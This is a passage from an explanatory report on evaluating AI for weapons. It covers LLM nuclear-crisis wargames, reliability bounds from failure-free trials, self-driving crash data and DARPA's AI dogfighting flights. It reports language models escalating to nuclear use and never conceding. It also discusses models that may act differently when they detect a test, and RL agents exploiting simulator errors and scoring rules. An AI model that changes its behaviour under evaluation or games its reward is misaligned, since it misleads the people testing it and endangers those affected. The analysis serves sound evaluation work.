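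Which model looks most dangerous depends on the measure. In the quiet scenario, Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average escalation score of the five models even though it occasionally launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 did nothing violent but scored more than twice as high. The score adds up actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many, so its frequent posturing added more to the score than Llama-2-Chat's rare nuclear strikes. A buyer looking for the least escalatory model would first have to decide which behaviour is worse, and most would disagree with the score.

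*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with human players. In its game, an American carrier group with an AI weapon aboard faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Players first recommend rules for using the weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the players recommend what to do next. The researchers ran the game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

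GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models were poor at imitating a range of people. Whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and they wrote that the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony".

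The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This had no significant effect on the choices of the experts or of any of the models. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the finding should still worry weapons testers because it suggests that users may pay little attention to test results.

### A nuclear crisis with newer models

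Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both assess the situation, forecast the other side's move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which need not match the announcement. They choose at the same time, from about 30 options that run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Every model met each rival six times and played itself once, so each took the part of a leader 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

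| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever picked one. When a model was losing, it at most reduced the force it used. The software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars happened this way, when the software raised an already drastic choice to the top of the scale, whereas Gemini chose its nuclear war deliberately.

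Most of the differences in the table are too small to support strong conclusions. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in three more games than GPT-5.2, which could easily be due to chance. At 95% confidence, Claude's zero in the last column is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

The effect of deadlines is harder to attribute to chance. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a difference this large in nuclear use would occur about three times in a thousand. The appearances were not fully independent, because GPT-5.2 played both sides of one game without a deadline. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other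 features of those scenarios may be partly responsible. Even so, weapons testers should take this result more seriously than any other from these games.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the missile question reports that the models "all quickly favored launching warheads", but GPT-5.2 mostly did not favor launching until it had a deadline.

The rules account for some of the aggression. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models could see the outcome of every turn, so they could have learned that restraint loses territory. A deadline strengthens the incentive to escalate, because nothing after the last turn counts and a player who is about to lose risks little by gambling. As in Hamilton's story, a machine that looks aggressive may only be following its scoring. But the rules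 can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even as it kept losing.

Of the studies here, Payne's games come closest to an independent check on Rivera and colleagues, since Lamparth and one of his co-authors worked on both of the 2024 studies. Payne changed the models, the rules and the scoring and still found that models escalate readily and rarely back down, which makes a quirk of one game a less likely explanation. The format itself may still contribute. Lamparth and colleagues cite research from long before language models in which the US military replaced human players with computer models and also saw more nuclear use.

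### From a text game to a weapon

None of these models was steering a vehicle, and Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A buyer of something like Fury, whose models steer vehicles, has to ask how much of this behaviour would carry over.

The wording of the instructions strongly affects how the models behave. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without three orders from the President, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With the orders included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often and more often let the AI weapon run fully automatically. The only change in GPT-4o was that it became less inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. In Payne's games, a written profile describes one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and some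 bravado. Playing that leader, Gemini described its own "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool. Payne presents unpredictability as Gemini's strategic personality, but the profile plainly supplied some of it. He responds that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive pattern in either role.

Sensitivity to wording makes the games less reliable as predictions, but a buyer also needs to predict that sensitivity. If an extra sentence about protecting friendly troops makes a planner like Fury's more likely to shoot, commanders should know before they start writing orders.

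The games also don't test perception. The players receive a written description of the crisis, so they may doubt what the enemy intends, but they don't have to work out whether an object is a tank. A weapon's model works from camera images or radar tracks and can misidentify what they show, so even a restrained planner can still attack a bus if the recogniser has labelled it a missile launcher.

The time available for a decision also differs. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn. At an assumed 50 words a second, one decision would take about 24 seconds, more than a quarter of the time in Michael's missile scenario. To save time, engineers might well make a weapon's model answer without first writing out its reasoning. The model could then choose differently, and the long deliberations in the games would be evidence about a different configuration from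 the one deployed.

Human players, including the 214 experts, may act differently in a game than in a real crisis because nobody can die in the game. A language model takes in text and puts out text whether or not there is a real missile, so the lack of real stakes can change its output only if something in the input shows that the scenario is a game.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

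The input could often reveal that a model is being tested, and the model may behave differently as a result, even without any intent to deceive. Volkswagen's diesel cars used ordinary software to detect emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. A language model could learn a similar habit without anyone intending it if its training rewarded caution mainly on inputs that look like safety tests.

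Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. But the countries had colours for names, and the models could conduct foreign policy only by choosing from a list of 27 actions. The training text of a large language model contains plenty of wargames, so a model could easily recognise this scenario as a simulation.

The error could go in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the totals alone. A model that becomes cautious when it detects a test will look safer in the game than it is in use, while one that treats the crisis as a board game may play to win, making the results exaggerate the danger.

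Experimenters can look for the effect by running the same crisis twice, once with the obvious giveaways and once written as ordinary military messages. If the model's choices differ, the original result is a poor guide to real use. If they don't, that is mildly reassuring, but only about the giveaways the experimenters thought to change. Experimenters can also check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an exercise, although a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

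Hardware tests have the same problem as text tests. A drone on a test range receives the coordinates of the range, and it may see the same few plywood targets every week.

### What the games are still good for

The case for running such games anyway is that they cost little to run and can put every model through the same test. If two models get the same crisis in the same words and one launches far more often, the difference comes from the models, however artificial the crisis. Some tendencies also seem to carry over from one game to another. Payne points to an earlier tournament he ran with a colleague using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Over nearly 32,000 decisions by an older generation of models, Google's exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating. In Payne's open-ended nuclear games, Gemini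 and GPT-5.2 behaved recognisably like their predecessors.

A model's behaviour in one test doesn't always predict how the next version will behave, or how the same model will behave in another kind of task. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 was among the most violent models and GPT-4 among the least, though both came from the same company. The appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude would refuse to help in a military operation, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances in simulated crises. The court's fear and the simulation result could both be accurate for their own settings, since the versions, instructions and tasks all differed. A buyer would want to test for both refusal and overeagerness on the job the model will do.

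A bad result in a game generally deserves more attention than a good one. Testers who had run only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be restrained, and they would have been wrong about how it behaves in the same kind of crisis with a time limit. A bad result may be a product of the game's rules, but it is usually worth running another test to find out. Payne recommends that safety evaluations vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

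Suppose a language model plans attacks for the example drone, and testers want to know how time pressure affects it. They write 200 situations in which the target's identity is doubtful and the right answer is to wait. They run each situation twice, and the second time they add a sentence saying that the attack window closes in two minutes. Say the model requests an attack in 6 of the 200 situations without the deadline and in 31 with it. These numbers don't measure the failure rate in combat, because the testers made up the situations and no sensor was involved. But the engineers now know to vary time pressure in the flight simulator and on the range, where they might otherwise have left it fixed. They can also try keeping the deadline out of the model's instructions and having the runtime monitor enforce it.

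## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose engineers remove the deadline from the example drone's instructions, and it then gets all 200 doubtful situations right. A commander would still want to know how often it will attack the wrong thing in use. Serious failures should be rare, so a test programme may well record none, and testers need to work out how much they can conclude from that. Self-driving cars are the best civilian case to learn from, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and US regulators require companies to report their crashes.

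### From clean miles to an upper bound

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

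The same reasoning works for any trial that testers can repeat. Call the chance of failure in one trial p.

1. The chance that one trial passes without failure is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n.
3. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Testers look for the rate at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
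4. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. It is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the cars, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles.

If the true failure rate were above the 95% confidence bound, a failure-free run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, but confidence is a property of the method, as Kalra and Paddock point out in a footnote.

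Showing that the cars are "no worse" than human drivers takes the least driving. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have a good chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Measuring the death rate takes longer for safer cars because there are fewer deaths to count.

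### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed 275 million in July.

The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, but Waymo's summary combines deaths and serious injuries in one category. Its percentages imply about three crashes in that category, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. If one of the three was fatal, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

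The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and puts the reduction at 81%. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in a small sample from Austin, Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

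IIHS could calculate these crash rates only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the others don't publish their mileage. Similarly, a weapons buyer could not calculate a failure rate if a supplier reported its failures but not its number of attempts.

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive this far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo built up most of its record while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. A weapon has no peacetime equivalent of passenger service, so an armed force has to decide whether to deploy it after far fewer trials.

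### The bound for the example drone

For the drone in Hamilton's story, a useful trial is a mission that gives it a real opportunity to attack something it shouldn't, and a failure is a wrongful attack. The table applies if every trial is failure-free and the force will use the drone 5,000 times.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible | Expected wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses at that rate |
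|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4,750 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5 |

A drone that completes thirty trial flights without a failure could still make as many as 475 wrongful attacks. That number is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since a drone that never makes a mistake would also pass all thirty. To rule out a rate of more than one wrongful attack in 1,000 uses, a force has to fly about 3,000 trials without a failure.

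A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the requirement, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If it fails once, testers would need about 4,740 trials in all, with no further failures, to support the original claim.

Flying 2,995 trials at ten a day would take 300 days. Engineers can disconnect the weapon rack and record each release command, so the drone doesn't have to fire anything. But each trial has to include something the drone might wrongly attack, so a flight over empty desert doesn't count.

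### What the formula depends on

The calculation is correct only if the trials are independent, the software stays the same, and the trials are a fair sample of real operating conditions. These conditions are difficult for a car company to meet and harder for an armed force.

If the thirty flights consist of six scenes flown five times each, and the scene alone determines whether the drone makes a mistake, the testers have six independent trials and the bound rises from 9.5% to 39%. Flights on one range in one week, with the same trucks in the same sunlight, could easily be this repetitive.

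Failures in use can also share a cause. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, recalls that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left clusters of Waymo cars stopped at intersections. The cars had all met the same unusual condition at once. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might therefore produce one wrongful attack every few months, or none for a year and then five in an afternoon when several drones meet the same misleading target. The average would be the same, but in the second case nobody would have time to ground the fleet before the fifth attack.

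Software updates make it hard to accumulate many trials of the same version. A force that flies 100 trials a month and updates the model every month will have 3,000 trials after two and a half years, but no version will have more than 100. On their own, 100 failure-free trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3%, or about 150 wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses. In wartime, updates may come more than once a month.

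Waymo deals with the problem by pooling miles from all its software releases, which it defends as normal practice in vehicle safety research. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether the fleet has reduced injuries, but it can hide a fault in the current version. Waymo itself treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and answers it with other tests. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether a Waymo update had stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had fully installed the update. (The fleet also drove many more miles in that period, so the count doesn't prove that the update made no difference.)

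Waymo's greatest advantage over a military force is in operating conditions. It can find out how its cars will behave in Phoenix by driving them there. Its figures don't cover freeways or places with much snow, but it can stay out of both until it has tested there. A force usually cannot practise over the territory where it will fight, and its opponents will change their behaviour once they have met the drone.

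The people supporting the machine are part of those conditions too. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo's record therefore reflects how its cars perform with remote helpers. Trials with an attentive operator watching one drone over a perfect radio link are poor evidence about a tired operator watching four, or about a drone whose link an enemy is jamming.

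Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). An engineer looking for software faults might leave this death out, but the benchmark for human drivers includes deaths regardless of who was to blame, so a fair comparison should include it. For the example drone, a hard case might be an attack on a real missile launcher with a bus parked beside it. If testers wait until after the flight to decide whether such an attack was wrongful, they can always excuse it and report a clean record.

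### Evidence from outside the trials

Few programmes will fly 2,995 varied trials for every version of the software, so testers look for ways to use what they already know. In a Bayesian analysis, they explicitly state how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials, which is called the prior, and then revise it using the results.

If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, then after thirty clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.2%. This is almost the same number as before, but it is now a probability about the failure rate itself. The average failure rate, weighted by probability, is 3.1%, so the force should expect about 156 wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses. That is a better planning figure than 475 for anyone who accepts the starting assumption, though few engineers would think a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% one.

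Now suppose they argue that earlier versions and simulator runs are worth 1,000 clean live trials. The limit is then 0.30% before the drone makes any new flights, and thirty clean flights lower it only to 0.29%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the older evidence. If a sceptical reviewer counts the same evidence as only 100 live trials, the limit after the thirty flights is 2.3%, almost eight times as high. The gap arises because the two sides disagree about how closely the old versions and the simulator resemble the drone the force is buying, and thirty more flights will do little to settle that.

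Using the original formula also involves this judgement, because it gives earlier evidence no weight. That is too little if an update changed one line of the navigation software and left target selection alone. The Bayesian version has the advantage of letting a reviewer see the weight and argue about it.

Simulation can supply enormous numbers of trials. If a simulated drone flies 100,000 missions without a wrongful attack, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in the simulator is below 0.003%. But suppose one real mission in 200 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke drifting across the target. Nobody knows what the drone will do in those missions, and 5,000 real missions will include about 25 of them. Another million simulated flights wouldn't reduce that number, because they would leave out the smoke too.

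Testers can also stage situations they suspect will cause failures. If a bus stops beside the target in one mission in 100, thirty randomly chosen trials have a 74% chance of never including it. A tester can instead stage this situation twenty times. Suppose the drone attacks wrongly in four of them. Twenty flights have then exposed a serious fault, but 20% is not the failure rate in use, which also depends on how often buses stop beside targets. If that happens in one mission in 100, this fault alone would cause about 10 wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses. If it happens in one in 10, the fault would cause about 100. The force therefore needs intelligence officers to estimate how common traffic is near enemy missile sites.

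A search for failures that finds none is harder to interpret. It is reassuring if the searchers were skilled and had plenty of time, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply because they didn't pick their cases at random.

### Cummings's case for testing in the real world

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that developers are in danger of relying too much on simulation. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorts Californian self-driving car crashes from 2023 into four groups:

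| What went wrong | Share of crashes | Anticipated during development? |
|---|---|---|
| The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there | 50% | No |
| The car handled someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| The car missed a real obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| The car perceived the scene correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

By her account, 83% of the crashes were of kinds that became apparent only once the cars were on real roads. Weapons use similar computer vision, so they probably have hidden faults too, and a developer who tests only in simulation may never find them. She also argues that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them the way remote staff assist cars, which makes testing beforehand more important. She thinks a ban on AI in weapons is impractical and wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges.

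The 50% figure is the weakest part of the evidence. Cummings infers false detections from crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. These make up about 30% of human crashes, so a 50% share is suspicious, but the share can also rise because other kinds of crash have become rare. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, nearly half of the injury crashes between its cars and other road users were front-to-rear collisions, yet there were 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. Their share is high largely because Waymo avoided 96% of the expected injury crashes at intersections. Cummings's data is older and includes other companies, so phantom obstacles may still explain many of her cases, but the share alone isn't enough to tell how many.

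Her best example, which doesn't depend on percentages, is a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck the pedestrian, who fell underneath, where it had no sensors to detect her. It then pulled over to the kerb as if the road were clear, dragging her about 20 feet. A simulation would have revealed this failure only if someone had thought to include a pedestrian under the car.

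The same is true of a test range, which is a gap in the argument. Cummings's evidence comes from public roads, where strangers do things that no tester planned. A range has real sunlight, dust and vibration, so tests there should be good at finding false detections, which she suggests may come from shadows or low sun. They are much less likely to include a surprising action by someone else, because testers plan what people do there too. Exercises with soldiers who are free to improvise would probably be more like the roads of San Francisco.

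Her case against putting generative AI in weapons relies partly on results from GPT-4 and a 2023 study of image generators. These results are weak evidence about the models a military would buy today, but the argument for real-world testing doesn't depend on them.

### The reply from simulation

The strongest reply is that real-world testing produces very few dangerous moments, so relying on it would mean either waiting for centuries or learning from casualties. Kalra and Paddock reached this conclusion themselves, and recommended simulation, among other methods, to supplement road tests. In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, and do so again for each new version of the software. Since the Cruise accident, developers have no excuse for leaving a pedestrian under the car out of their simulations. Some of the most important trials for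 a weapon, such as an attack near a crowd, also cannot be staged with real people.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its driving software in the reconstructions. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Gathering this evidence on the road would have required waiting for fatal crashes to happen.

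But humans had caused these crashes, so reconstructing them can show that the software avoids human mistakes but won't reveal new kinds of accident. The car that dragged a pedestrian, for example, made a mistake that Cummings thinks a human driver would be unlikely to make.

Cummings objects to relying on simulation alone, and Kalra and Paddock want it to supplement road tests, so the practical disagreement is about how to divide a limited budget between simulation and physical tests. The Department of Defense recommends extensive simulation together with "live, virtual, and constructive testing", which combines real equipment with simulated surroundings and forces. For instance, the example drone could fly over an empty range while software adds a bus to its camera images. The test would include real wind, vibration and radio delay without putting bus passengers at risk.

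A force with only thirty live flights would do better to use them to check the simulator than to try to prove a failure rate. Testers could run each flight in the simulator first, record when the drone should ask to attack and how confident its recogniser should be, and then compare these predictions with the live flight. Thirty close matches in varied conditions would still leave the bound at 9.5% on the live evidence alone, but they would give a reviewer more reason to trust the simulated flights. A single large mismatch would be a reason to stop counting the simulated flights as evidence until someone had explained it.

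## From simulator to live trial with the X-62A fighter and the Navy's drone boats

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that trained AI pilots in a simulator to fly dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. In December 2022 the AI pilots took control of a modified F-16, and engineers could see how much of what the pilots had learned still worked in the air.

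### How an AI pilot learns to dogfight

In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in ACE's first contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five fights, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the event.

The entries ranged from hand-written rules to models that learned everything for themselves. Many of the AI pilots in ACE learned by reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Hamilton's story assumed. For a dogfight, it works roughly like this:

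1. The simulator gives the program, which engineers call an agent, the position, speed and heading of both aircraft.
2. The agent outputs stick and throttle commands. At first these are close to random.
3. The simulator uses a mathematical model of the F-16 to calculate where the aircraft will be a fraction of a second later. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the fight ends.
4. Software scores the fight, with points for hits and deductions for crashing.
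5. An algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that commands that tended to lead to high scores become more likely.

An agent that flies at random will almost never get a shot, so it has almost no points to learn from. Developers therefore use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent. They can also start with easy opponents and bring in harder ones later. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one of the competing teams used both techniques. The team trained separate components for different parts of a fight and another that chose between them.

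Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's agents practice in millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best agents facing increasingly capable opponents. Shield AI later flew its agents in ACE.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Heron's agent won its early rounds by flying straight at its opponent, firing head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity notes that training rules normally keep human pilots at least 500 feet apart and don't let them face off directly.

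The simulator made this tactic much easier than it would be in the air. According to an Aviation Week report on the trials, it gave both sides perfect information, represented the gun as a cone in front of the aircraft, and put no safety bubble around either aircraft. Banger told FlightGlobal that the agent exploited shots he would not be comfortable taking, because he might run into something.

Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 miles an hour cover 1,760 feet a second, or 100 feet in about 0.06 seconds. If the real aircraft takes a tenth of a second longer to respond than the simulated one, the two will be 176 feet closer than the agent's training allowed for, which is enough to turn a narrow miss in the simulator into a collision.

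Every simulator contains errors, and reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that exploit the errors that help them. Suppose a simulator models turns almost perfectly but, at one speed, lets the aircraft turn 20% more tightly than it really can. A human pilot might never notice. Over millions of simulated fights, though, an agent will win more often when it turns at that speed, and training will make it do so more and more. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong in the situations where a trained agent spends most of its time.

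Engineers can reduce the problem by varying the aircraft's weight, drag and control delays from fight to fight, so that no single value is worth exploiting, but this helps only with the quantities they think to vary.

According to one comment in FlightGlobal, it was welcome that the agents were "capitalising on precisely those limitations", because this revealed tactics that people reject as too risky. That is a good reason to run a contest, but exploiting the limitations also makes the 5–0 score a poor predictor of a real fight.

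### Twenty-one flights

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) describes the organisers' plan to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-sized aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme skipped the small drones and saved at least a year. It could do this because it had the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In the first flights, agents from four developers fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons.

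The Air Force reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates the flights to between December 2022 and September 2023. In the final month of testing, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In these passes the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would put them just over a second from colliding if that was their closing speed.

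The agents had to keep several sets of rules, some for flight safety and some for the use of weapons:

- They had to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and avoid the ground and other aircraft.
- They had to obey the training rules for air combat.
- They had to respect weapons engagement zones and have a clear line of fire.

According to Shield AI, the limits that would stop a fight included flying below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but did not have to during the dogfights. A Test Pilot School colonel quoted by The Debrief says the campaign had no violations of the training rules.

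Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won the dogfights, citing national security. The programme manager added that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the tests. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force Secretary, had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he didn't make clear whether he meant live or simulated fights. His qualification about how the test was structured matters as much as his claim that the AI wins. The public evidence that the agents flew safely is therefore much better than the evidence of how well they fought.

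### What changed between the simulator and the air

DARPA's programme manager said after the first flights that the team had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", but did not say what they were. Shield AI says that on early flights, pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the target, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

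This fault probably came at least as much from the scoring as from the simulator's physics. Shield AI required its agents to kill the opponent in more than 90% of the simulated fights they began with an advantage, and an agent could meet that standard while flying in a way that alarmed the pilot aboard. An experienced pilot recognised the problem, which a more accurate model of the F-16 might not have exposed.

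The company tested each agent's software in a digital environment, then connected it to real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally flew it under supervision. The ground test can reveal mismatched units or late messages without risking an aircraft, but it won't show how a real aircraft responds to a gust of wind, because the hardware still receives simulated motion.

Lockheed Martin has since routinely compared the simulator with the aircraft. In tests of missile-evading AI on the X-62A, its engineers used live flight data to make the simulation match the aircraft's real behaviour, and tested updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026). The company says it could send those updates to the aircraft confident that they would perform as expected. A buyer could check that claim by asking for the predictions written before each flight and the results recorded afterwards.

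### What 21 flights can prove

If we count each of the 21 flights as one trial and a breach of the training rules as a failure, the formula for failure-free trials gives an upper confidence bound of 13% on the failure rate per flight. An agent that broke a rule on one flight in eight, on average, would have about a 6% chance of completing all 21 without a breach.

Even the 13% bound holds only if the same software flew every time. Agents from four developers flew in the first tests alone. If they shared the 21 flights equally, each had about five, and five clean flights give a bound of 45%. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* also reports that engineers retrained the agents daily and updated the control software overnight for the next morning's flight. A version that flew only once has a bound of 95%.

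Counting each flight as one trial may set the bound too high, since each flight included many test points. If each flight had ten independent fights, there would be 210 trials and the bound would fall to 1.4%. But fights on the same flight share the same software and weather, and usually the same opponent, so outsiders can't tell how many count as independent.

Flying such a new version made sense because the aircraft had pilots on board and a safety trip system, a form of runtime assurance, so safety didn't depend on the agent's record. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, these safeguards let the team fly an updated agent within hours without airworthiness problems. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over. The commandant of the Test Pilot School also told Breaking Defense that there was no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

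### Uncrewed fighters in 2025 and 2026

Kendall said ACE contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that take direction from a pilot in a crewed one. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. (Anduril calls its aircraft Fury, but it is unrelated to Scout AI's system of the same name.) Defense One (2026) reports that Anduril's first flight was delayed by several months because of the company's work on semi-autonomous software.

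On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a safety review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these figures to decide how far to move the control surfaces. If it places the centre of gravity too far forward, for instance, it may raise the nose too sharply. The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

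The autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The AI pilot chooses manoeuvres, and the autopilot handles the basics of flying. A perfect AI pilot would not have corrected the autopilot's figures, and a safety monitor that handed control from the AI to the same autopilot wouldn't have helped either.

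General Atomics doesn't say how the miscalculation arose or why earlier tests missed it. One possible explanation is that the simulator and the autopilot shared a wrong figure. If engineers enter the same incorrect weight in both, simulated takeoffs won't reveal the error. A live flight can, because it depends on the aircraft's actual weight. But this aircraft type had been flying for more than seven months before the crash, so even successful live flights hadn't ruled out a serious fault in fairly basic software.

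The Air Force called its approach "failing forward", meaning that it accepts more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. It is better to find a fault by losing an uncrewed aircraft over the Californian desert than by losing one in a war. But the Air Force ordered both designs into production in June, only weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying, and General Atomics said manufacturing was already well under way. Faults that testers find from now on will be more expensive to fix if they require changes to the airframe.

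Both aircraft have since fired missiles. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 at a digital target. The YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal bay in November, also at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

Testers worked up to the YFQ-44A's missile shot in stages. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes flights with inert weapons to check the handling, followed by tests of the data link to confirm that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. This is sensible developmental testing, and it shows that an operator's order can reach the missile and that the aircraft can release it safely. It provides little evidence about hitting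 an enemy aircraft that is trying to escape.

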